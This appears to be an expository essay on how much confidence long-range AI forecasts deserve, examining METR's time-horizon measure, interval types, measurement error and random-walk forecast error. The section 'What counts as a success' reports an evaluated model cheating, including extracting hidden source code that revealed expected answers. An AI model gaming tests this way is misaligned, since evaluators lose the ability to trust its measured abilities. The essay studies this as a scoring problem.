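# How much confidence can long-range AI forecasts carry when the record is short?

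## What does a stated confidence level on an AI forecast claim?

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to cause some kind of harm by a given date. They often give the estimate as a range with a confidence level, such as an 80% interval for the year of a milestone. The confidence level matters to anyone who has to act on the forecast, since a government that expects a change within a two-year window will plan differently from one that allows for a twenty-year window. But the records behind these forecasts are short. The best-known one starts in 2019, and forecasters extend it almost as far forward as it reaches back.

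That record comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems on software tasks. METR measures a system's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Three statements based on this measure look similar. In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729 minutes). In the same release, it estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days) (METR, 2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the release of an AI that can complete month-long software tasks.

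One of these intervals concerns an existing system, another the past pace of a whole field, and the last an event that has not happened. Readers need to know how METR gets from a set of tasks to a date to see what would show each interval wrong.

### From timed tasks to a date

The current suite has 228 tasks. One of the short ones, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Converting a data file to another format by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an expert estimate if it has no usable times. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

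Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *p(t)* is the chance that the system completes it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as *t* grows. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives a time horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% time horizons.

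A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours; the system usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

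Release dates play no part in any of this, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out. They come in when METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the day of its release and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth, and its slope translates into a doubling time. The date of a milestone is then the point at which the extended line reaches the chosen task length. If *D* is the doubling time, the wait from a model with time horizon *h* to a target *H* is

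$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2(H/h).$$

Kwa and colleagues work through an example of when AI would reach a time horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours. OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. If o1's true time horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years.

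The same calculation with METR's January 2026 figures, a time horizon of 320 minutes and a doubling time of 131 days, gives five doublings in about 1.8 years. That puts the milestone in the second half of 2027, before the start of the 80% interval in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. They wrote that the milestone could come as soon as early 2027 if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued, but they presented that trend as an alternative to the interval and did not include it.

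### Three kinds of interval

The interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is a confidence interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, under which a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The true value stays fixed while the interval changes from sample to sample. METR imitates repeated sampling by bootstrapping. It redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random from those it has, refits the curve each time, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. An earlier estimate for the same model was 4 hours 49 minutes, and one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote in a later note for METR of having no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

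A large new batch of tasks of the same kind would count against such an interval if the model's time horizon on them came out at, say, two hours. Whatever AI companies release next year is irrelevant to it. METR came close to running this test when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals, but the test was easy to pass because most of the tasks were the same.

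The interval around the doubling time also concerns past models, because it describes the slope of a line through them. A doubling time of 200 days for those models on a different set of tasks would count against it, but a slowdown in 2027 would not. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's time horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be hard lowers all the time horizons together and leaves the slope much the same.

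The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produced the interval. Most readers instead take it to mean that the truth has a 95% chance of lying between the two printed numbers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found this misreading in every population that researchers had studied, including experienced and well-educated people.

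Readers want a credible interval. To calculate one, the analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values before seeing the data, and updates it with the data under some model. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the resulting belief. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's confidence interval, converted to months, is 3.5 to 5.3 around the same estimate. The two ranges are similar, but the confidence interval describes how a procedure behaves, while the credible interval describes what someone who accepts the model and the prior should believe. The reanalyst adds that the credible interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the human task times as known exactly.

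A forecast of a future date needs a prediction interval, which Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, defines as an interval estimate for an unknown future value. A prediction interval must allow for error in the trend line, as a confidence interval around the line does, and also for the distance between the line and what actually happens.

The 80% interval for month-long tasks is presented as a forecast of when a real system will arrive, but it was calculated from uncertainty about a trend line. Kwa and colleagues altered their data at random thousands of times, refitted the line each time and recorded when it crossed 167 hours. The spread of those dates shows how precisely the data fix the line, but a real system could reach 167 hours before or after the line does. They also say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks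 resemble real work, and that the calculation includes neither. The forecast can be checked by whether a system with a one-month time horizon appears between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A miss would not prove the 80% wrong, since even well-calibrated 80% intervals miss one time in five.

### Coverage, calibration and the single event

Testing a stated confidence level takes many forecasts. If a forecaster publishes twenty 80% intervals and the label is accurate, about sixteen should contain the outcome. The share that does is called the coverage. If only twelve do, the coverage is 60%. A procedure with true coverage of 80% would do that badly only about 3% of the time, so the label is probably wrong. Fourteen would be weak evidence against the label, because a sound procedure scores fourteen or fewer about one time in five. These probabilities assume that the twenty outcomes are independent. Twenty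 forecasts that rest on one AI trend will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than twenty independent forecasts would.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should happen. Forecasters can also state a range with quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* forecasts the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% quantile of about 15 hours and an 80% quantile of about 40 hours. The range from about 15 to about 40 hours is therefore a 60% interval. This forecast may be hard to score because METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

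The first AI with a one-month time horizon can arrive at most once, so an 80% interval for its date cannot describe how often the date would fall inside over repeated trials. It can mean that forecasters have used the same procedure on many comparable questions and about 80% of their intervals contained the outcome. That claim depends on which questions are treated as comparable. The 80% can instead express a belief, and the forecaster should then be willing to bet at four to one that the date falls inside the interval. A single outcome cannot refute such a belief, but it counts against it if the forecaster had given that outcome almost no probability. Either way, support for the 80% has to come from other forecasts by the same person or method, and these are scarce. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma,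 Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts on which to check calibration.

### Where the percentages come from, and what they leave out

Long-range AI forecasts have three main sources. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, as METR does. Simulation models represent how computing power and research effort produce progress, often with AI speeding up its own development. Modellers run them many times with different parameter values, so the resulting percentage depends on the ranges they chose. In the AI Futures timelines model, according to METR, changing a single parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes can move the forecast date of the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Expert judgement comes from surveys, forecasting platforms and individuals, and the answers depend strongly on how the question is worded. In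 the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Whichever source a forecast has, the width of its interval depends on which doubts the forecaster let in. Lists of these doubts are an old item in forecasting. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from Australia's central bank, has a mismeasured starting point, imprecise parameters, shocks that accumulate, a wrongly specified model and an economy that changes during the forecast. For AI they reduce to four layers:

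- Measurement: the points on METR's chart are estimates, so even the present level is uncertain.
- Parameters: a dozen or so leading models fix the slope of a line only roughly.
- Year-to-year noise: the best available system runs ahead of the trend in some years and behind it in others.
- Model form: exponential growth may be the wrong curve for the past, or may stop being the right one. Statisticians also call this structural uncertainty.

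A confidence interval depends on assumptions about every source of uncertainty it leaves out. Someone who computes a range from parameter error alone assumes perfect measurement, no noise and the right curve, whether or not they say so. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, estimates when METR's trend will reach a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. Its bands run from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the dates produced by 10,000 random resamplings of the models. It notes that these bands do not include the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, and that the dates hold only if the trend continues. METR computes its own interval for the doubling time by resampling the tasks and keeping the list of models fixed, so that interval leaves out the uncertainty from the sample of models.

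Such omissions make intervals too narrow even in ordinary forecasting. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a common family of methods, contained only 71% to 87% of later values. It attributes the shortfall to forecasters usually allowing for the random error term but ignoring other sources of uncertainty.

How much the missing layers matter depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches compared with the length of the record behind it. Let *h* be the forecast distance (no longer the time horizon in METR's formula) and *T* the length of the record, both in years. A shop that uses five years of sales to plan the next three months has a ratio *h/T* of 0.05. Kwa and colleagues had about six years of models and a central date about four years off, a ratio near 0.7. An analyst who thinks the pace changed in 2023 and fits only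 the models since then has less than three years of record at the start of 2026. For a four-year forecast, the ratio is then about 1.5. The shorter record may well describe the present pace better, but it is too short to test a four-year forecast. Even the six-year record leaves only two years for fitting the line if four are set aside for the test.

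## How uncertain are the data points that the forecast is fitted to?

METR's six-year record covers a dozen or so leading models, and the time horizon of each is an estimate. The errors in these estimates are largest for the newest models, where the forecast starts, and many of the errors affect several points at once because METR gave the models the same tasks. Forecasters usually fit a line as if the points were exact, or as if their errors were unrelated and tended to cancel, and neither is true of METR's data.

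### What METR's interval includes

METR's success curve is easiest to inspect in terms of odds. If *p* is the chance that a system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and τ₅₀ is the system's 50% time horizon, the logistic formula becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log \tau_{50} - \log t).$$

An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is

$$\tau_{80} = \tau_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

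When β is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. A smaller β gives a shallower curve and a wider gap between the two horizons. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The two horizons are not independent measurements, because both are calculated from the same two fitted parameters. METR points out that improving on very hard tasks can lower a system's 80% time horizon.

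METR fits each system separately, usually on eight attempts at each task. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives a task from a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n* so that large families do not dominate. The bootstrap resamples families, then tasks, then attempts. This order matters because repeated attempts at a task add little new information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Treating eight attempts as eight independent pieces of evidence would make the interval much too narrow.

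METR says the intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper end is so uncertain because no task in the suite at that time took a person more than 30 hours, and the model solved some of the hardest ones. With so few failures on long tasks, the success curve could plausibly cross 50% at a much longer task length. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

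The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks were chosen and how the attempts turned out. It holds fixed the shape of the curve, the human task times and the rule for what counts as a success.

### The shape of the curve

Until March 2026, METR's fitting code mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. This does little to the long trend, since GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are almost eight doublings apart. But the mistake had made progress look slightly faster than it was, because it pushed the two ends of the series in opposite directions.

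Even with the corrected curve, failures on very short tasks can raise a strong system's estimated time horizon. The logistic formula gives such a system almost no chance of failing these tasks, but real systems occasionally do. Each failure makes a steep curve fit the data much worse, so the fitted curve is shallower, and for a strong system a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated the effect by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, which lowered its estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9.

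METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One forced all systems to share a single slope, another capped the success rate at 99.5%, and others used curves with thicker tails or simple running averages. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and its 80% time horizon by a factor of two. METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared slope predicted best, but several quite different curves did about as well as METR's own.

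Nguyen and Fithian took the shared-slope version as their baseline and relaxed a different assumption. METR's formula implies that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their first statistical model replaces the straight line with a flexible rising curve *f*, the same for every system:

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here α*ⱼ* is the ability of system *j*. The second model also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around *f*, and accounts for similarities among tasks in the same family and among repeated attempts. By their point estimates, both models beat the baseline on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy.

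The fitted *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI systems than a two-minute one. A system in this range has a similar success rate across all these lengths, so it is hard to estimate the exact length at which that rate drops to 50%. The change therefore matters most for six systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly coincide with the baseline.

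Nguyen and Fithian disagree with METR about how to express ability in human hours, but they do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled the abilities from their second model, the results matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart seems to track something stable even where the conversion to human time is poor. The conversion is still a problem for forecasts because the one-month milestone lies at 167 hours, far beyond the longest task in their data, and nobody knows whether *f* stays straight over that distance. At the same rate of improvement, another flat stretch would bring the milestone closer and a steep one would delay it.

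### The choice of tasks and their lengths

METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When METR excluded the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% time horizons moved by 5% to 10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the difference came from five machine-learning research tasks that METR took from a larger set called RE-Bench. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in half of its attempts or fewer, while its successor succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the newer model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects instead that the model is just good at this type of task. If so, the 12-hour and 7-hour figures are both legitimate, but for slightly different selections of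 tasks.

Other selections of tasks give very different time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's curve, these rates would correspond to a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours, whereas METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours eight months earlier. The comparison is loose because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, so the selection of tasks may affect the length of the time horizon far more than its growth rate.

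The human times are also less certain than they look on a chart. METR had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. By comparing repeated timings of the same task, METR worked out that about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of the true length. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

Errors in recorded task lengths don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded length is too high. Systems that complete these tasks therefore get credit for more human work than they did. When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent 50% time horizons fell by 10% to 15%. METR also used SIMEX, a technique that adds extra noise to the data, measures how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowered Claude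 Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and cannot rule out a correction for leading models of anywhere from zero to 60%.

A forecast depends more on which models' time horizons need correcting than on the size of any one correction. METR calculates that noise in the task lengths had no substantial effect on 50% time horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it substantially raises only the newest points.

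### What counts as a success

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

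| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The scoring decision alone separates the lowest and highest values by more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, so the interval is extremely wide.

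METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible way to assess a model's risk, but a forecaster cannot use that conclusion as new evidence that the trend has continued.

### When the tasks change

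METR has to add harder tasks to keep measuring better systems, and each addition changes the test. For the January 2026 version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. The additional long tasks helped make the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

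The task revisions also changed the trend. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Extending each trend line from its own estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 puts a one-month time horizon 2.3 years away on the old suite and 1.8 years away on the new one. The six-month difference comes mainly from the task revisions, though the two lines also rest on slightly different sets of models. METR considers the new suite an improvement and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

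Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the time horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its suite. If the new suite had multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, the slope on a logarithmic scale would be 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, which accounts for most of the change that METR reported.

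The evidence for the exact slope is weak. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, the regression treats the old measurements as free of error, and a sample of seven systems can reveal only large departures from 1. The interval also treats the systems as independent, although they attempted the same tasks. The direction is better supported because it agrees with the changes in METR's own figures.

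METR published another revision in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks should give better estimates for the strongest models, but combining old and new values in one trend again requires a reliable way to convert between task suites.

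### Errors that the points share

Independent errors shrink when an analyst averages over many points. Shared errors do not. Suppose that each model's measured time horizon, counted in doublings, has an error with standard deviation σ, and that a share ρ of the variance is common to all *n* models. The average error then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If an estimate's interval extends a factor of two each way, its standard deviation is about half a doubling. METR's January 2026 release had 11 models that led the field when they appeared. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 0.15 doublings. If half the error variance were common to all the models (an illustrative figure), the standard error would be about 0.38, and ten times as many models would only reduce it to 0.36.

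Some errors do not affect the slope of a trend because they move all the points by the same number of doublings. For example, METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. If the increase were the same for tasks of all lengths, the doubling time would not change. Testing models on the same tasks also makes a comparison between two models somewhat more precise than either model's own estimate.

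This protection fails when the error varies with the length of the task. The positions of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 all depend on the same few long tasks, and METR had never timed a person on most of them. If the recorded lengths are too high, all of these models are placed too high, while GPT-4's position doesn't change.

An error in the latest measurements changes the slope more when the record is shorter, as a rough calculation with two points shows. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about 35 months later, had one of 12 hours. This implies a doubling time of about 139 days. Using METR's noise-corrected value of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 lengthens the doubling time by 9%, to about 151 days. If the line starts instead at OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 with a time horizon of about 40 minutes, the same correction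 lengthens the doubling time by almost 20%, from about 102 days to 121.

An ordinary regression can't detect an error that the task suite introduces into all the points, because it derives its margin of error from their scatter around the line. If a task suite stretches the logarithmic scale by 20%, the slope and the scatter both grow by 20%, so the estimated pace is wrong but looks as precise as before. METR avoids part of the problem by resampling the tasks when it calculates the interval for its doubling time. Someone who fits a line to the published points as if they were independent will get an interval that is too narrow.

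Measurements from other programmes could expose a shared error, but there are few of them. Costa assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's January 2026 suite. The results were as concentrated as if they had come from fewer than two equally represented sources. Only seven of the systems had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so forecasters who want to model progress against compute rather than time have even less data. Costa selected the sample for a particular analysis, and a fuller survey of AI evaluations could give a lower share for METR. But the 52 results share tasks and scoring methods, so they cannot count as 52 independent confirmations of a trend.

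METR has responded to doubts about its modelling by saying that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside its published intervals, which are very wide. This holds for Claude Opus 4.6, but only just when several choices are combined. METR's lowest combined estimate is 5 hours 9 minutes, close to the bottom of the published range of 5 to 66 hours. METR got this figure by using only private tasks, capping the success rate and correcting for noisy task lengths. The figure has its own sampling error, and an interval around it would extend well below five hours.

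The reply also applies only to individual points. Most of the alternatives METR tested lower the newest 50% time horizons and affect the older ones less, so the doubling time can become longer even if every adjusted point stays inside its own interval.

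## If the trend continues, how fast does forecast error grow?

Even if METR measured every model perfectly and time horizons kept growing exponentially on average, a forecast would still be somewhat wrong, because AI systems don't fall exactly on the trend. The size of the error depends on whether departures from the trend fade or last.

### Departures that fade and departures that last

Let *y* be the logarithm of a model's time horizon, counted in doublings. The usual method fits a fixed line:

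$$y_t = a + \mu t + e_t$$

Here μ is the growth per year and *eₜ* is a random error independent of the errors in other years. If the best model of one year is a doubling above the trend line, the forecaster still expects the next year's best model to be on the line. A forecaster who knew the line exactly would give equally wide 90% intervals for one year ahead and twenty years ahead.

A random walk with drift instead starts each year from wherever the last one ended:

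$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift μ is again the average growth, and *nₜ* is the shock of that year. A model that comes out a doubling above expectation now raises every later forecast by a doubling, because growth continues from the new level. All past shocks remain in the present value:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_t$$

AI progress probably contains both kinds of departure. A new training method that works remains available in later years, so its effect lasts, while a measurement error doesn't affect later systems. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake that inflated recent time horizon estimates, and correcting it didn't change what future models will be able to do.

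Forecasters who extend METR's trend mostly use the fixed line. The bands in *The Customer Is the Builder*, for example, treat each AI model's departure from the line as unrelated to the next one's. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, chose the random walk for technology costs. Many of their series had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few for the standard statistical test to distinguish between the fixed line and the random walk. They preferred the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short range. METR's record covers only about seven years, so it gives even weaker grounds for choosing between the two.

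### The error formula

Farmer and Lafond assume that the yearly shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *K*. The forecaster estimates the growth rate as the average of the last *m* yearly changes:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

In the derivation, *m* is the number of year-to-year changes, which require *m* + 1 years of data, although the paper once loosely calls *m* the number of data points. The estimated rate is the average of these changes, and it depends only on the first and last observations because the values in between cancel out.

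The forecast for *h* years ahead is the present value plus *h* years of estimated growth. Subtracting it from what actually happens leaves the error:

$$\text{error} = h(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+h})$$

The bracket on the right contains *h* independent shocks, each with variance *K*², so its variance is *hK*². The estimated growth rate is off by the average of *m* past shocks, which has variance *K*²/*m*. That mistake repeats every year of the forecast, which multiplies the error by *h* and its variance by *h*². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

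$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term is future noise, which no amount of past data can remove. The second is the error in the growth rate, which is small for short forecasts and becomes the larger term when *h* exceeds *m*.

The forecaster has to estimate *K* as well, from the spread of the same *m* changes. A handful of changes can easily look calmer than the process behind them, and the interval is then too narrow. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond divide the error by its estimated standard deviation and show that the result follows a Student *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom:

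$$\frac{\text{error}}{\hat K\sqrt{h + h^2/m}} \sim t(m-1)$$

A *t* distribution looks like a normal one with thicker tails, and the tails are thickest when *m* is small.

METR's record since February 2019 provides about seven yearly changes. With *m* = 7, a 90% interval extends 1.94 estimated standard deviations each way, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. Five years ahead, √(*h* + *h*²/*m*) is √(5 + 25/7), or about 2.93, so the interval extends about 5.7*K* each way. Treating the growth rate and *K* as known would give 1.64 × √5 × *K*, or 3.7*K*. If *K* is one doubling a year, the wider interval extends 5.7 doublings, a factor of about 50, each way.

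| Years ahead | Half-width with rate and *K* estimated | Half-width with both known | Factor each way, estimated (*K* = 1) | Factor each way, known (*K* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1*K* | 1.6*K* | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.0*K* | 2.8*K* | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 5.7*K* | 3.7*K* | 50 | 13 |
| 10 | 9.6*K* | 5.2*K* | 760 | 37 |

The value of one doubling a year for *K* is illustrative, but a rough calculation suggests it is reasonable. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page, lists METR's early time horizons, from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 to 36 seconds for GPT-3.5. Adding METR's figures for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 gives five gaps between leading models, over which time horizons grew by 1.5, 1.1, 2.5, 2.0 and 3.6 doublings a year. Adjusted for the unequal lengths of the gaps, the spread in these rates corresponds to a *K* of about 1.1. Five gaps give only a loose estimate of *K*, and the figures come from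 two versions of the task suite and contain measurement error.

Even so, a *K* of this size would greatly widen published forecast intervals. METR's 2025 forecast for month-long (167-hour) tasks had an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. For comparison, consider a random walk with the starting point and doubling time of METR's worked example, a trend based on about six yearly changes, and a *K* of one doubling a year. The upper edge of its 80% band reaches 167 hours in late 2027 and the lower edge in late 2033, so the date interval is about six years wide instead of two.

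In a random walk, testing more models would do little to narrow the uncertainty in the growth rate, because that uncertainty depends on the number of years the record covers. Twenty more models from the same seven years would leave it almost unchanged and would only improve the estimate of *K*. On a fixed line with independent errors, by contrast, every additional model makes the slope more certain.

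### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on the past costs and prices of other technologies. They started with 66 series from chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For every possible year in each series, they fitted the model to the six years of data ending that year (*m* = 5) and compared its forecasts with what happened later. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the estimated *K* so that they could compare errors across volatile and steady technologies.

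The errors grew with distance roughly as *h* + *h*²/*m* predicts. But the mean squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula allows. Farmer and Lafond explain the difference by autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good year to follow another good year. They add it to the model by letting part of each shock carry over:

$$n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

The *v* terms are independent from year to year, and θ is the share of each one that carries over into the next year. A positive θ makes errors accumulate faster, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to have the same sign.

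With θ = 0.63, the model matched the size of the errors at nearly all distances. Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets to see how far the errors would deviate from the predicted *t* distribution by chance. The real errors were within the normal range for θ = 0.63, with p-values of 0.16 to 0.21. They were well outside it for θ = 0.25, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.011, and even further outside for θ = 0.

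The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of these same errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25. The backtest is therefore better evidence for how errors grow with distance than for how large they are. It also shows that the simple formula would have given intervals that were too narrow. In the example with *m* = 7, a θ of 0.63 increases the half-width at five years from 5.7*K* to roughly 7.3*K*. If *K* is one doubling a year, that is a factor of about 160 each way instead of 50, although the formula with autocorrelation is only approximate for so few changes.

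When Farmer and Lafond used longer records, raising *m* from 4 to 16, forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if growth rates are stable. They also found little sign of unusually frequent extreme shocks. Progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast at the longest horizons, but the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

The choice of the 53 series probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to judge whether the technology had improved, but a forecaster working partway through would not have had the later data. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The results therefore describe forecasts for technologies that turned out to improve, and nobody forecasting AI knows yet whether its present trend will turn out the same way.

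*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later repeated the backtest on 51 of the 53 technologies using experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production instead of time. On such a curve, unit cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows at a steady rate, the paper's error formula reduces to the same *h* + *h*²/*m*. The observed errors were again compatible with the model, this time with a carry-over of 0.19.

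Experience curves beat simple time trends only slightly, even though Lafond and colleagues gave them the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Cumulative production grew so smoothly in most of these industries that it added little information beyond the date. This second test uses nearly the same data as the first, so it is not independent confirmation. Lafond and colleagues warn that the sample is probably strongly biased, because the series come from published studies of experience curves. They also found that the best-fitting carry-over changed with *m* and with the maximum forecast distance, which suggests that the model is not quite right.

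### Confidence borrowed from other technologies

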